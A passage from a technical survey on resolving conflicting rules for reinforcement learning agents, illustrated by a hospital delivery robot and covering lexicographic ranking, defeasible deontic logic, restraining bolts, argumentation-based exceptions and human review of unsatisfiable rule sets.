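The outcome also depends on whether the thresholds apply to averages or to individual actions. The controller in Giuseppi and Pietrabissa's *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) checks each action separately in the current state. Waiting breaks R3's threshold and route B breaks R2's, so the controller would take route A on every trip.

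| Ranking method | Route A | Route B | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3, R2, R1 without thresholds | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| R3, R2, R1 with thresholds on the average | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| R3, R2, R1 with thresholds on each action | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| R1, R2, R3 with thresholds on the average | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Giuseppi and Pietrabissa train a separate neural network for each rule and one for the main task, so an engineer can change the thresholds later without retraining. If no policy meets all the limits, the controller meets as many as it can in order of rank. They note that the outcome then generally depends on the order, as in the last row of the table.

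### How many rules can hold together

If some policy meets every threshold, the order of the rules makes no difference, and the problem is an ordinary constrained MDP. Otherwise, as Tercan and Prabhu explain, the main task is to find the largest $k$ for which a single policy can meet the top $k$ thresholds.

The simplest search tests the top rule alone, then adds the others one at a time until the set becomes infeasible. In the hospital example, R3 alone is feasible, and so are R3 and R2 together, but adding R1 makes the set infeasible. So $k$ is 2, and the robot gets as close to R1's threshold as the other two rules allow. Each test requires solving a constrained MDP. A binary search can reduce the number of tests, and it works because adding a rule can never make an infeasible set feasible. With 25 rules, it would need at most five tests instead of up to 25.

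The search depends on telling when a set of rules is infeasible, and a rising multiplier is not reliable evidence of this. An engineer who stops a test too early could wrongly conclude that R2 is impossible to meet and drop it.

Tercan and Prabhu show that an agent can fail even in a tiny maze if it learns a value for each objective and applies the thresholds to its actions at every step. The agent's first objective is to reach a goal, and its second is to avoid bad tiles on the way. It receives a reward only at the goal, and discounting makes that reward worth less from further away. If the threshold equals the full reward, only the final move into the goal satisfies it. Everywhere else, the agent chooses actions only to get closer to the goal and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action satisfies the threshold because the agent could still reach the goal later, so it may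 never go there.

A hospital robot that ranks R3 first could fail in the same ways. It might never take a detour around a wet floor, or it might always plan to deliver the medicine later.

Tercan and Prabhu's solution changes the policy directly. At each update, their algorithm finds the highest-ranked objective that is still below its threshold and the direction that would improve it fastest. It then adjusts that direction to avoid harming higher-ranked objectives. When the first objective was to avoid bad tiles, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes, but only 4 of 10 did when the first objective was to reach the goal. This is progress on problems where the shortcut fails completely, but the method is still too unreliable in a small maze to be used in a hospital.

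### When no single reward will do

Large enough penalties can rank any finite set of choices with known outcomes, as the weights of 1, 5 and 50 did for the hospital. This raises the question of whether a strict order ever adds anything. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) answers it by starting from preferences instead of algorithms.

They build on the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which concerns preferences between lotteries, or outcomes with probabilities attached. The theory has four axioms:

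- Completeness: a person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers the first of three lotteries to the second, and the second to the third, also prefers the first to the third.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers.
- Continuity: for a good, a middling and a bad lottery, some mixture of the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one.

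If preferences satisfy all four, a single number for each outcome can represent them. In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that without continuity each outcome needs a list of numbers, and that preferences follow the lexicographic order of those lists.

Shakerinava and colleagues then add an axiom called Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any lottery with a chance of it, however small, is worse than every lottery with none. Suppose giving a patient the wrong medicine is such an outcome, and the robot can either wait or attempt a delivery with a probability ε of a mix-up. Delivering is better than waiting when ε is zero and worse when ε is anything above zero. No value of ε makes the two equally good, so continuity fails and no single reward can represent the preference.

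A large penalty doesn't solve the problem. If a correct delivery earns 10, waiting earns 0 and a mix-up costs a million, the robot will still attempt the delivery whenever ε is below about one in 100,000. A larger penalty lowers that figure but never to zero. Two numbers are enough, however:

$$u(o) = \begin{cases} (0,\; v(o)) & \text{if outcome } o \text{ is safe,} \\ (-1,\; 0) & \text{if it is the unsafe outcome,} \end{cases}$$

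where $v$ is an ordinary utility for safe outcomes. The expected value of the first entry is minus the probability of disaster. The agent minimises that probability first and uses the second entry only to break ties.

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) turns a ranking with tolerances into a single reward, but it does not contradict this. Its reward is minus infinity, which is not a real number, for any action that falls too far short of the best on a higher-ranked task. The penalties also depend on values the agent has learned in a particular environment.

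Their formula also compares each action with the best of all possible actions for the task, not with the best one that the higher rules still allow. With small tolerances, this would rule out every action in the hospital example, because R1 forbids route A, R2 forbids route B and R3 forbids waiting. A ranking always leaves at least one action only if each rule filters the actions that the higher rules have kept.

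Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that a ranked problem with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that never randomises and is optimal from every starting state. The best policy in a constrained MDP may have to randomise, like the robot that divides its trips 80–10–10. Because a strict ranking doesn't require randomising, the ward can know what the robot will do tonight. However, the proof assumes discounting for every entry in the list, including the top one, so it has the same problem with distant disasters as Kasenberg and Scheutz's approach.

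The paper itself says that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded against each other, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

### Leaving some rules unranked

Staff may agree that R3 comes first but disagree about whether a wet floor matters more than a quiet ward. Censi and colleagues allow for this with rulebooks, which are sets of rules with a partial ranking. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it. Designers can rank one rule above another, rank the two equally, or leave them incomparable. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) uses the same definition.

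Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, $x$ violates some higher-ranked rule less. If R3 outranks both other rules and those two are incomparable, routes A and B both rank above waiting, but neither ranks above the other. Censi and colleagues regard such gaps in the ranking as useful because they leave engineers free to decide where the people who wrote the rules have no view. The engineers then add priorities until the planner has a complete order.

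How a rule measures violations matters as much as its rank. If a speed-limit rule outputs only 0 or 1, slowing down after a car has broken the limit doesn't lower its violation score, so Censi and colleagues suggest measuring how long the car speeds and by how much. For unavoidable collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies.

Some of the rulebook's rankings are easy to accept. Avoiding collisions ranks above staying in lane, so a car that can't stop in time crosses a double line to avoid an obstacle. In another example, crossing the line would mean hitting an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those caused by others, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. Applied strictly, that order would prefer a severe crash caused by someone else to a minor one for which the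 car was to blame, and someone has to justify that preference because the formalism only applies the ranking it is given.

Wray and colleagues arrange objectives in a similar graph, with a separate tolerance on each link. A single chain gives a lexicographic order, while a graph in which several objectives each limit the same final one gives a constrained MDP. A designer can therefore combine ranking and constraints, for example by ranking the few rules that warrant it and giving the others budgets. Wray and colleagues tested the approach in simulation and on a real robot that had to reach a goal, monitor one room and avoid another.

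### Tiny risks and noisy estimates

Suppose a lift on route A breaks down on 2 trips in 1,000, and a door on route B jams on 1 trip in 1,000. Either failure leaves the medicine undelivered. With R3 at the top, the strictly ranked robot now takes route B every time. It disturbs the ward on 1,000 trips to save one delivery, and R2 has no effect on the choice. Real outcomes rarely tie exactly, so the top rule can end up determining nearly every decision.

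Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, deals with this by giving each rule an acceptable level of risk. If $\rho_r(\tau)$ is the risk that a planned trajectory τ poses to rule $r$, and $\gamma_r$ is the acceptable level (not a discount factor), the planner counts only the excess:

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho_r(\tau) - \gamma_r,\; 0\}.$$

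With a level of 1% for R3, both routes count as safe deliveries, so R2 determines the choice and the robot returns to route A. The designer can measure risk differently for each rule, for example by the expected violation, the worst case or the average of the worst 10% of cases. Wongpiromsarn proves that the resulting preferences never form a cycle. The comparison between two plans also does not depend on which other plans are available, which is an advantage over Alcaraz's tolerance.

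However, the robot can now trade the rule off against other goals when the risk of breaking it is below 1%. It would accept a 0.9% chance of failing to deliver if that made the ward slightly quieter. A defender of strict ranking could reject this compromise for the few outcomes that fit the Safety First axiom. But if every movement carries some risk of the worst outcome, a robot that follows the strict ranking should stay in its charging bay, unless staying there is also dangerous.

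Errors in learned values make small differences even more troublesome. In the lift example, an error of just over 0.001 in the estimated risk of either route could reverse the robot's choice. With weights of 1, 5 and 50 instead, the expected penalties would be 1.1 for route A and 5.05 for route B, and the same error would change either by only about 0.05. Alcaraz similarly justifies allowing a tolerance by noting that unfinished training can leave two equally good actions with values of 0.999 and 0.998. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa note that standard deep Q-learning tends to overestimate values, which could prevent their controller from meeting its limits, so they used a variant that reduces the bias.

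Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (a different paper from the one on axioms) that a car that ranks its objectives strictly may stay still for a negligible gain in clearance. Their car learns the distribution of possible returns for each action and objective, not just the average. It scores each action by how close its distribution is to the best available, and treats two actions as tied if their scores differ by less than a tolerance. Avoiding collisions and staying on the road rank first, followed by keeping clear of risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

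The tests used simulated junctions that were not used in training, with traffic at 50%, 75% and 100% of the maximum. The table gives the share of runs in which each version succeeded.

| Training method | 50% traffic | 75% traffic | 100% traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of objectives | 73.7% | 51.3% | 43.4% |
| Full ranking, tolerance 0.4 | 76.3% | 58.0% | 45.5% |
| Full ranking, tolerance 0.2 | 81.6% | 67.9% | 63.7% |
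| Partial ranking, tolerance 0.2 | 79.7% | 63.0% | 64.2% |

This is the best experimental evidence here that ranking can beat weighting, although it comes from only three training runs per method and one set of weights. With the tolerance set to 0.4, most of the advantage in heavy traffic disappeared. Abouelazm and colleagues did not report results with no tolerance, so the stationary car remains a theoretical prediction. Even the best fully ranked version collided in 35.3% of runs in the heaviest traffic, compared with 53.8% for the weighted sum.

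### One order for every occasion

A fixed order can also be wrong in some circumstances. Wongpiromsarn describes a highway with a limit of 65 miles per hour on which most people drive at 80. Obeying the limit and keeping up with traffic can each increase the risk of an accident, and the safer choice may depend on the road and the time of day. In the hospital, ranking R3 above R2 makes sense for a heart drug but not for vitamin tablets at three in the morning.

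One reply is to learn a different order for each context. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, starts with an initial ranking of groups of rules and a set of human preferences. Its algorithm tests swapping each pair of groups, keeps the swap that most improves agreement with those preferences, and repeats until no swap helps. The adapted rankings matched human preferences significantly better than the initial one. Some improvement was inevitable on the data used to choose the swaps, but the result still suggests that a single order does not suit every driving situation.

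The hospital could instead split R3 in two, with "do not leave urgent medicine undelivered" at the top and "do not leave routine medicine undelivered" at the bottom. The robot would then cross the wet floor with the heart drug and wait with the vitamins. Such changes need care because, as Censi and colleagues show, a new rule can overturn some of a rulebook's existing preferences unless it is added at the bottom.

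Reordering the rules does not help if one of them does not apply. If the nurse meant R2 only for visitors and trolleys, a robot that ranks its rules still crosses the wet floor on every trip, because its cost function counts the alternative as a breach of R2.

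## Writing exceptions into the rules

If the nurse never meant R2 to stop a silent robot carrying urgent medicine, the hospital's three rules conflict in the cost function but not in what the staff intend. Writing the exception into R2 is then a more direct remedy than relaxing, weighing or ranking the rules.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. Nobody would want to punish the parent, but a cost function based only on the speed limit assigns the same cost to this trip as to speeding on a joyride.

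Such a cost changes what the agent learns in training. Suppose a fifth of the hospital's deliveries are urgent, and the staff want the robot to cross the wet floor on those trips. If it crosses on every urgent trip and no others, R1 still has an expected cost of 0.2, twice its budget. The multiplier then rises and penalises urgent and routine crossings equally, so training discourages the urgent crossings the staff want.

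If R1 instead reads "do not cross wet floors unless the delivery is urgent", the robot can take route A on an urgent trip and obey all three rules without any change to the budgets.

### Rules that other rules can override

In classical logic, a new fact never removes an earlier conclusion. If a wet floor implies that the robot must not cross, learning that the medicine is urgent makes no difference. Exceptions need a logic in which further information can withdraw a conclusion. One such system is defeasible deontic logic, which has three kinds of rule. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, illustrates them with birds:

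- A strict rule has no exceptions, such as "a sparrow is a bird".
- A defeasible rule holds unless something contradicts it, such as "a bird flies".
- A defeater only blocks a conclusion. "It is a penguin" stops the program from concluding that the bird flies.

The logic also has a superiority relation, which states which of two conflicting rules prevails. The hospital could write R1 and its exception as

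$$r_1:\ \text{wet} \Rightarrow_O \neg\,\text{cross}, \qquad r_2:\ \text{urgent} \rightsquigarrow_O \text{cross}.$$

The double arrow marks a defeasible rule, the wavy arrow marks a defeater, and the O shows that the rules concern obligations. If the floor is wet, the program concludes that the robot must not cross. If the medicine is also urgent, $r_2$ blocks that conclusion and R1 becomes a defeated norm, meaning that a stated exception or a stronger reason sets it aside in that situation. The robot may then cross but does not have to. To require the robot to cross, the staff would need another defeasible rule that outranks $r_1$.

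Programs also need rules about what counts as what, which logicians call constitutive norms. Suppose the law forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but lets them turn right if it is safe. As Neufeld points out, an automated car cannot treat the second rule as an exception to the first unless its rules also specify that turning right counts as proceeding. It also needs a definition of "safe", which might exclude moving within a metre of another object. The hospital would likewise have to define "urgent".

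Often nobody has stated which of two conflicting rules prevails. A common default is to prefer the more specific one, and *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) cites several logicians who have argued for this. A rule about urgent deliveries over wet floors would therefore override a rule about wet floors in general. This ranks the rules, but only in the circumstances the exception names. Ranking R3 above R1 lets any delivery justify a crossing, whereas the written exception covers only urgent ones.

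### Filtering actions and learning from violations

In 2021, Neufeld and three colleagues connected this logic to a reinforcement learning agent through a program called the normative supervisor. At each step, the supervisor translates the norms and the facts of the current state into logical rules. A theorem prover, SPINdle, works out which actions the norms forbid, and the supervisor removes those actions from the agent's options. The agent then chooses the remaining action with the highest estimated value. If every action breaks a norm, another component scores the actions by how much of the normative system each one violates, and the supervisor allows only those that violate the least.

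The supervisor can handle an exception without retraining the agent, but it checks only the current step. Neufeld describes a car whose road runs into private property that it must not enter. The supervisor does not intervene until the car reaches the boundary, so the car has to turn back even though a better route was available from the start. If the car could not turn back, it would be forced to break the rule even though every earlier step was legal. Alcaraz adds that a small violation now is sometimes better than a worse one later, which the supervisor cannot take into account.

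Neufeld's 2022 method uses the same logic during training. In this report's terms, the cost function becomes

$$c(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the norms and the facts in } s \text{ prove that } a \text{ is forbidden,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent learns to predict future violations as well as future reward. One version uses lexicographic selection, ranking violations above reward. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies minimise violations. Doubling the penalty doubles every policy's expected total penalty, so the policies stay in the same order.

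The tests used a version of Pac-Man on a 5-by-3 grid with one ghost. Eating the ghost earns 200 extra points, but a norm requires Pac-Man to be benevolent, and constitutive norms state that eating a ghost counts as eating a person, which is not benevolent.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary training, with filter | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 |
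| Trained on violations | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| Trained on violations, with filter | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

The filter alone prevented every violation but ruined the agent's play, because it removed moves the agent had learned to rely on. Training on violations preserved the score, but the agent still ate about a sixth as many ghosts as before. The two methods work best together, since adding the filter removed nearly all of the remaining violations and raised the share of games won. Most of those violations must therefore have been avoidable.

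Neufeld then added a norm that explicitly permitted Pac-Man to eat the ghost. The agents trained on violations returned to exactly the results of ordinary training, and the original duty of benevolence did not need rewriting.

In the case of the dying child, one norm forbids speeding and another requires it in the emergency. If the second outranks the first, the program derives a duty to speed and records no violation. Neufeld thinks this is right when the conflict is outside the agent's control. If the agent's own conduct created the conflict, some penalty may still be appropriate, to discourage it from getting into that position again. For example, a parent might have ignored the child's symptoms all afternoon. The 2022 method treats that parent the same as one who did nothing to cause the emergency.

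### Duties that begin with a breach

Some rules, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only once another rule has been broken. Suppose the hospital keeps R2 and adds "if you do enter the quiet ward, switch off your alarm". The robot can stay out, enter silently or enter with its alarm on. Staying out is best, but entering silently is clearly better than waking the patients.

A cost function that only records whether the robot broke the instructions gives entering the ward a cost of 1, whether the alarm is on or off. A robot that has to go through the ward therefore has no reason to switch off the alarm.

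The 2022 method has the same defect because its program contains strict rules that allow the agent only one action at a time. A duty to stay out therefore forbids every other action, including entering silently. Because strict rules override defeasible ones, the duty to be silent never takes effect, and both kinds of entry receive the same penalty.

Preferring specific rules can also make a program overlook a violation. The alarm rule applies only inside the ward, so it is more specific than the ban on entering. If the program always lets the more specific rule win, it might conclude that a robot that enters silently has done nothing wrong. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* warns that specificity can interfere in this way with the possibility of violating a norm.

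Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, explain the difference between an exception and a contrary-to-duty obligation using a standard puzzle about holiday cottages. The puzzle has three rules: there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. The third rule is an exception, so a seaside owner with a fence of any colour breaks no rule. The second is a contrary-to-duty obligation. An inland owner with a fence does better by painting it white, but still breaks the first rule by having it.

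Both rules begin with "if", and grammar alone does not show which one cancels the ban. Hospital staff would have to decide whether crossing a wet floor when it is urgent is entirely acceptable, or still a breach that the robot should commit as carefully as possible.

Neufeld's 2024 paper handles contrary-to-duty obligations by counting violations instead of only checking whether one occurred. Entering silently counts as one violation and entering noisily as two. The paper also introduces a precomputed "normative filter", so the theorem prover no longer has to run at every step. In a constrained MDP, the hospital could get a similar effect with a separate cost function that is positive only when the robot is in the ward with its alarm on.

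### Restraining bolts

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) also gives each norm its own penalty, but without using a theorem prover. Restraining bolts are named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. In the original version, introduced by other researchers in 2019, an automaton tracks each rule and gives the agent a bonus for complying.

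Bonuses for compliance work badly for conditional rules. An agent complies with "do not cut wood when you are at a tree" at every step it spends away from trees, so it can collect more bonuses by prolonging the episode. Neufeld and colleagues give an example of a travelling merchant with a discount factor of 0.9. The bonus has to be above 103 points per step to stop the merchant from cutting wood, but below 60 to stop it from loitering in a bandit area, so no single value prevents both.

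They therefore penalise violations instead. In one test, the merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and another 120 for failing to hand over its goods if bandits attacked there. The map forced it through one dangerous area, where it handed over its goods. It then avoided a second one, although the route through it offered more to collect. This depended on resetting the automaton after each violation. Without the reset, the merchant would have faced no further penalty after its first violation and would have entered the second area too.

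An exception works by giving back the penalty for a prohibited action. The merchant agent lost 100 points for cutting wood but got 100 back if it had no wood yet, so it cut wood once and then stopped. The amount given back has to match the penalty, because a larger amount would reward the agent for using the exception.

In this version, the researchers chose the penalties by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) calculates them from a ranking of the norms. In its example, reaching the market before sunset ranks above avoiding danger, and the only route there crosses a dangerous area. With the danger rule alone, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both rules, it crossed the unavoidable dangerous area and stayed out of the other dangerous area.

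The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering danger, even though the deadline was the more important norm. A smaller penalty was presumably enough for the deadline because the merchant already earns money by reaching the market. A penalty's size is therefore a poor guide to how much the designers care about a norm. Calculating the two penalties took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

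The 2025 version also learns a separate set of values for each norm, so an operator can suspend a norm without retraining the agent. In another test, the permission to cut wood began only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, cut wood at the second and then stopped cutting.

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) replace the tables of values with neural networks, which can handle larger environments, and search for penalties by training many agents. They use a larger Pac-Man maze with a blue ghost and an orange one. The table gives averages per game for agents trained with a deep Q-network, a neural version of Q-learning.

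| Norms | Score | Forbidden ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,490 | Not applicable |
| Do not eat ghosts | 869 | 0.009 |
| Do not eat ghosts, except the blue one | 1,214 | 0.053 |

Adding the exception recovered more than half of the points lost under the full ban. If the designers had meant to protect only the orange ghost, leaving out the exception would have lost those points needlessly.

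Another experiment tested whether an exception can resolve a conflict. A new norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, which conflicted with the full ban on eating ghosts. With the full ban in place, the agents broke the new norm in 41% of games. Exempting the blue ghost let Pac-Man obey both norms by eating it, but the agents still had to learn to do so. They broke the new norm in 17% of games with the exemption, and in 8% when the penalties were also changed.

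### Arguments for and against a norm

All these systems need someone to supply a consistent set of rules and exceptions. In a hospital, the pharmacy, the ward staff and the safety officer might each have different exceptions in mind. Alcaraz's 2026 architecture, π-NoCCHIO, represents each stakeholder with an avatar, a simple computer model of their reasoning, and uses the avatars' arguments to determine whether a norm applies.

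After every action, the program lists the facts of the new state, and each avatar produces the arguments that those facts support. Arguments that attack the norm are exceptions, and arguments that attack an exception can restore the norm. The program accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats the process until nothing changes. The agent has violated the norm if the norm is accepted and the agent has not complied with it.

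In the thesis's main example, a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company argues that the vehicle is a taxi, which has to stop for customers. This exception fails if the taxi is out of service, the road is a high-speed road, or there is a parking place nearby. Suppose an in-service taxi stops on a city road beside an almost empty car park. Nothing attacks the argument about parking, so the program accepts it and rejects the taxi's exception. That exception was the only argument attacking the norm, so the norm applies again and the taxi has violated it.

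During training, the taxi learns from such judgements. In a worked example, stopping at once for a customer is worth 100 points but breaks the parking norm. Driving to the parking place at 70 km/h is worth 80 points but breaks the speed limit. Driving there at 50 km/h is legal and worth 60 points, while 30 km/h is also legal but worth only 40, so the taxi chooses 50 km/h.

In the hospital example, the pharmacy could add "the medicine is urgent" as an attack on R1, and the safety officer could add "someone is walking on the wet floor" as an attack on that exception. The robot would then cross the wet floor to deliver a heart drug only when the floor was empty.

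If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can decide between them. If the norm's status remains undecided, the program treats the norm as not applying and records no violation. This default is questionable for a safety rule, because an unresolved disagreement between the pharmacy and the safety officer would leave the robot free to cross.

Alcaraz tested the architecture on a 10-by-10 grid, where a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a building. The norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road, with exceptions to the last two. Each agent trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop.

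In the first version, Taxi-A, the highest possible reward without a violation is 79, and the trained agent earned 77. The exception for taxis does not apply in the morning, when the taxi is out of service. The agent's clock advances only every five steps, so the agent could not tell exactly when the morning ended and lost two points by stepping back instead of collecting its passenger.

Taxi-B removes the time penalty until the passenger is on board and adds a reward for the pickup. The agent earned the maximum of 140.5 without a violation, partly by waiting until evening, when an exception allowed it to speed.

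Taxi-C tests whether a person can overrule an exception. With 10% probability, the program reimposes the speed limit even when the exception would apply, and adds a label to the agent's observations to mark the change. In the thesis, Alcaraz reports that the agent learned to slow down when this happened, and suggests making the most sensitive norms impossible to override because an attacker could otherwise switch them off.

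With 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks, the calculation took an average of 6 milliseconds. After training, the taxi no longer needs the avatars, so a company can keep its reasoning private. Investigators can reconnect the avatars after an accident. In the experiments, an agent learned exceptions and exceptions to exceptions in a small, fully described world. The results can't establish whether those exceptions were the right ones, because the program that trained the taxi also counted its violations.

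### Missing exceptions and mistaken facts

Someone still has to think of the exceptions. A program would excuse a car that moves right to pass a fallen tree, for example, only if its list of exceptions covers fallen trees or a broader category that includes them. Alcaraz acknowledges that finding the reasons that cancel a norm, and those that restore it, may be harder than writing the norm, and proposes an algorithm that learns these reasons from data.

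General exceptions can be misused. If the staff can mark any delivery as urgent, some will do it to get their medicine sooner, and R1 will gradually stop protecting anyone from wet floors.

The program must also recognise the facts an exception depends on. In their 2026 experiments, Neufeld and colleagues assume that the agent receives correct labels, and they warn that faulty labels would lead to missed or undeserved penalties. Even with correct labels, agents trained with another algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, ate the permitted blue ghost only 0.73 times per game, compared with 1.90 for the deep Q-network. The researchers think those agents had trouble telling the two ghosts apart. When the deep Q-network learned from images instead of a list of features, it ate about twice as many forbidden ghosts, because both ghosts turn pale when frightened.

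Such mistakes can be hard to notice. Suppose 20% of the hospital's deliveries are urgent and the software wrongly marks a tenth of the routine ones as urgent. If the robot crosses the wet floor on every trip marked urgent, it crosses on 28% of trips. More than a quarter of those crossings are unjustified, but the cost recorded under R1 is zero. If the exception were missing instead, the recorded cost would be high and somebody might investigate.

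An exception also removes the cost of an urgent crossing, although the floor is still slippery. The robot then has no reason to go round the largest puddle. The staff could restore that incentive with another rule, such as "if you cross a wet floor, drive slowly and sound a warning". Neufeld's suggestion of a smaller penalty for some justified violations would similarly encourage the robot to look for another way.

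Finally, exceptions do not remove every conflict. The urgency exception does not apply to routine deliveries, on which the robot must still cross the wet floor, enter the ward or leave the medicine behind. If 20% of trips are urgent, the three costs together average at least 0.8 per trip, while their budgets total 0.3. The exception therefore reduces the unavoidable overrun from 0.7 to 0.5, and the rules become feasible only if at least 70% of trips are urgent.

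The staff could also limit R3 to urgent medicine. The robot could then satisfy all three rules by leaving routine medicine behind. With the original budgets, it would make every urgent delivery but wait on 60% of all trips, leaving three-quarters of the routine medicine undelivered. If the staff consider that unacceptable, they have to decide whether delivering routine medicine such as vitamins justifies disturbing a ward or crossing a wet floor, because they have no other exception to write.

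## Asking a person to settle the conflict

A robot could use a penalty for relaxing rules, a set of weights or a strict order of priority to decide whether delivering a box of vitamins justifies disturbing a ward. Each of these reflects a judgement about what matters, which an engineer may have made while trying to keep training stable. The argument for asking the staff is that the judgement belongs to them. They wrote the rules, know what they meant, and will have to answer to the patient who slips or goes without a dose. They can also do things the robot can't, such as mop the floor.

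*An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) recommends handing the decision to a human review, an outside audit or an escalation procedure when an AI system's obligations conflict structurally. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) lets people negotiate over values such as privacy and autonomy, either at the design stage or while the system runs, but not over hard constraints such as safety. A hospital that followed this advice would never let its robot ask a nurse for permission to give a patient someone else's medicine.

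This works only if software detects the conflict, tells the staff in plain words which rules are involved, and offers them options. The robot has to stay safe until the answer comes, and someone has to record the answer so that the robot doesn't ask the same question again.

### Naming the rules that clash

If a robot has a dozen rules and reports only "infeasible", the staff learn little about what to change. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) presents one of the first systems that let people without technical training find out why a robot could not do a task and then correct their instructions. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues) gives a longer account of the work.

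Their program translates each sentence into linear temporal logic and combines the result with a map of the building. It then tries to construct a controller that obeys every sentence, whatever happens around the robot. If none exists, the program looks for a minimal core, a set of conditions that the robot cannot meet together but could meet if any one were removed. One method deletes the conditions one at a time. If deleting a condition makes the rest possible, that condition is part of the conflict and the program puts it back. Otherwise, the program leaves it out.

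Suppose the hospital has a speed limit as well as R1, R2 and R3. Deleting the speed limit still leaves the robot with no permitted choice, so the method leaves that rule out of the core. Deleting any one of the other three gives the robot a permitted choice, so all three stay, and the staff see only those rules. The method finds one core at a time, so if the rules contain two separate conflicts, the staff have to fix one and run the program again.

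The program also records how it derived each formula from the original sentence, so it can trace a conflict back to the user's words. In one example, a hospital robot is told never to use the camera in a restricted area, to avoid the lounge, to start in the central hall, and always to keep the camera on. Every room is restricted except the lounge, the closet and the kitchen. The program lists all four instructions, not just the two about the camera, because each contributes to the conflict. If the robot could enter the lounge, it could switch the camera on as it moved there from the hall. If it started in the closet, it could stay there indefinitely with the camera on. With a complete core, the user can therefore find remedies that leave the privacy rule unchanged.

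This kind of check is stricter than a budget on expected cost. The program would report a conflict even if the hospital floor were wet on only a few trips, because the robot must obey its instructions in every possible situation. Lignos and colleagues explain such cases with a game in which the user plays the robot and the program controls its surroundings. With the instructions "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen", the program moves the person being followed into the kitchen, and the user finds that the robot cannot follow.

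Lignos and colleagues tested their system on 14 people, who directed a simulated robot in a search for bombs and hostages. After the researchers excluded typing errors, jokes and other unusable input, the system understood 526 of 559 commands, or 94.1%. When it replied that it did not know how to "walk", people tried "go" instead. This is good evidence that specific feedback helps people rephrase a command. However, the participants did not have to repair conflicting rules, which the hospital staff would have to do. *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* also reports user studies of short explanations of why a planning problem has no solution.

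### Revising the rules before training

Asking a person is easiest before training begins, when nobody is waiting for the agent to act. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents N-Check, a method for checking rules written in a restricted form of English. For example, a robot that helps patients dress might have the rule "when the patient asks, start dressing within 10 minutes, unless the curtains are open". That rule could conflict with the needs of a claustrophobic patient who insists on open curtains.

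Eight people, some without technical training, wrote 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots and drones that look for diseased trees. N-Check found 62 problems, about one for every four rules, including redundant rules and gaps as well as conflicts. Some earlier tools compared only two rules at a time and would have missed the hospital's conflict. N-Check can compare more, but it would still need the floor plan to find that conflict.

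N-Check also tests whether a repair has made the rules too restrictive for the system to do its job or too weak to address the original concern. The test for restrictiveness should catch a repair that deletes R3 and leaves the robot idle. Deleting R1 would make the rules too weak, because nothing would protect people from slippery floors.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes the method's software, which highlights the cause of each problem. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) adds a language model because lawyers and ethicists find the output of another checker hard to interpret.

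Some programs also propose a repair. Lignos and colleagues mention work by Fainekos in 2011 and by Kim and colleagues in 2012 that returns a modified specification, and a 2013 system by Cizelj and Belta in which a person supervises changes that follow preset rules. Making as few changes as possible is a natural goal, but it doesn't settle the hospital conflict, because removing any one of the three rules is enough. A program could usefully show the staff all three options and what each would mean for patients, but the staff would have to use their judgement to choose.

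### Labelling conflicts during training

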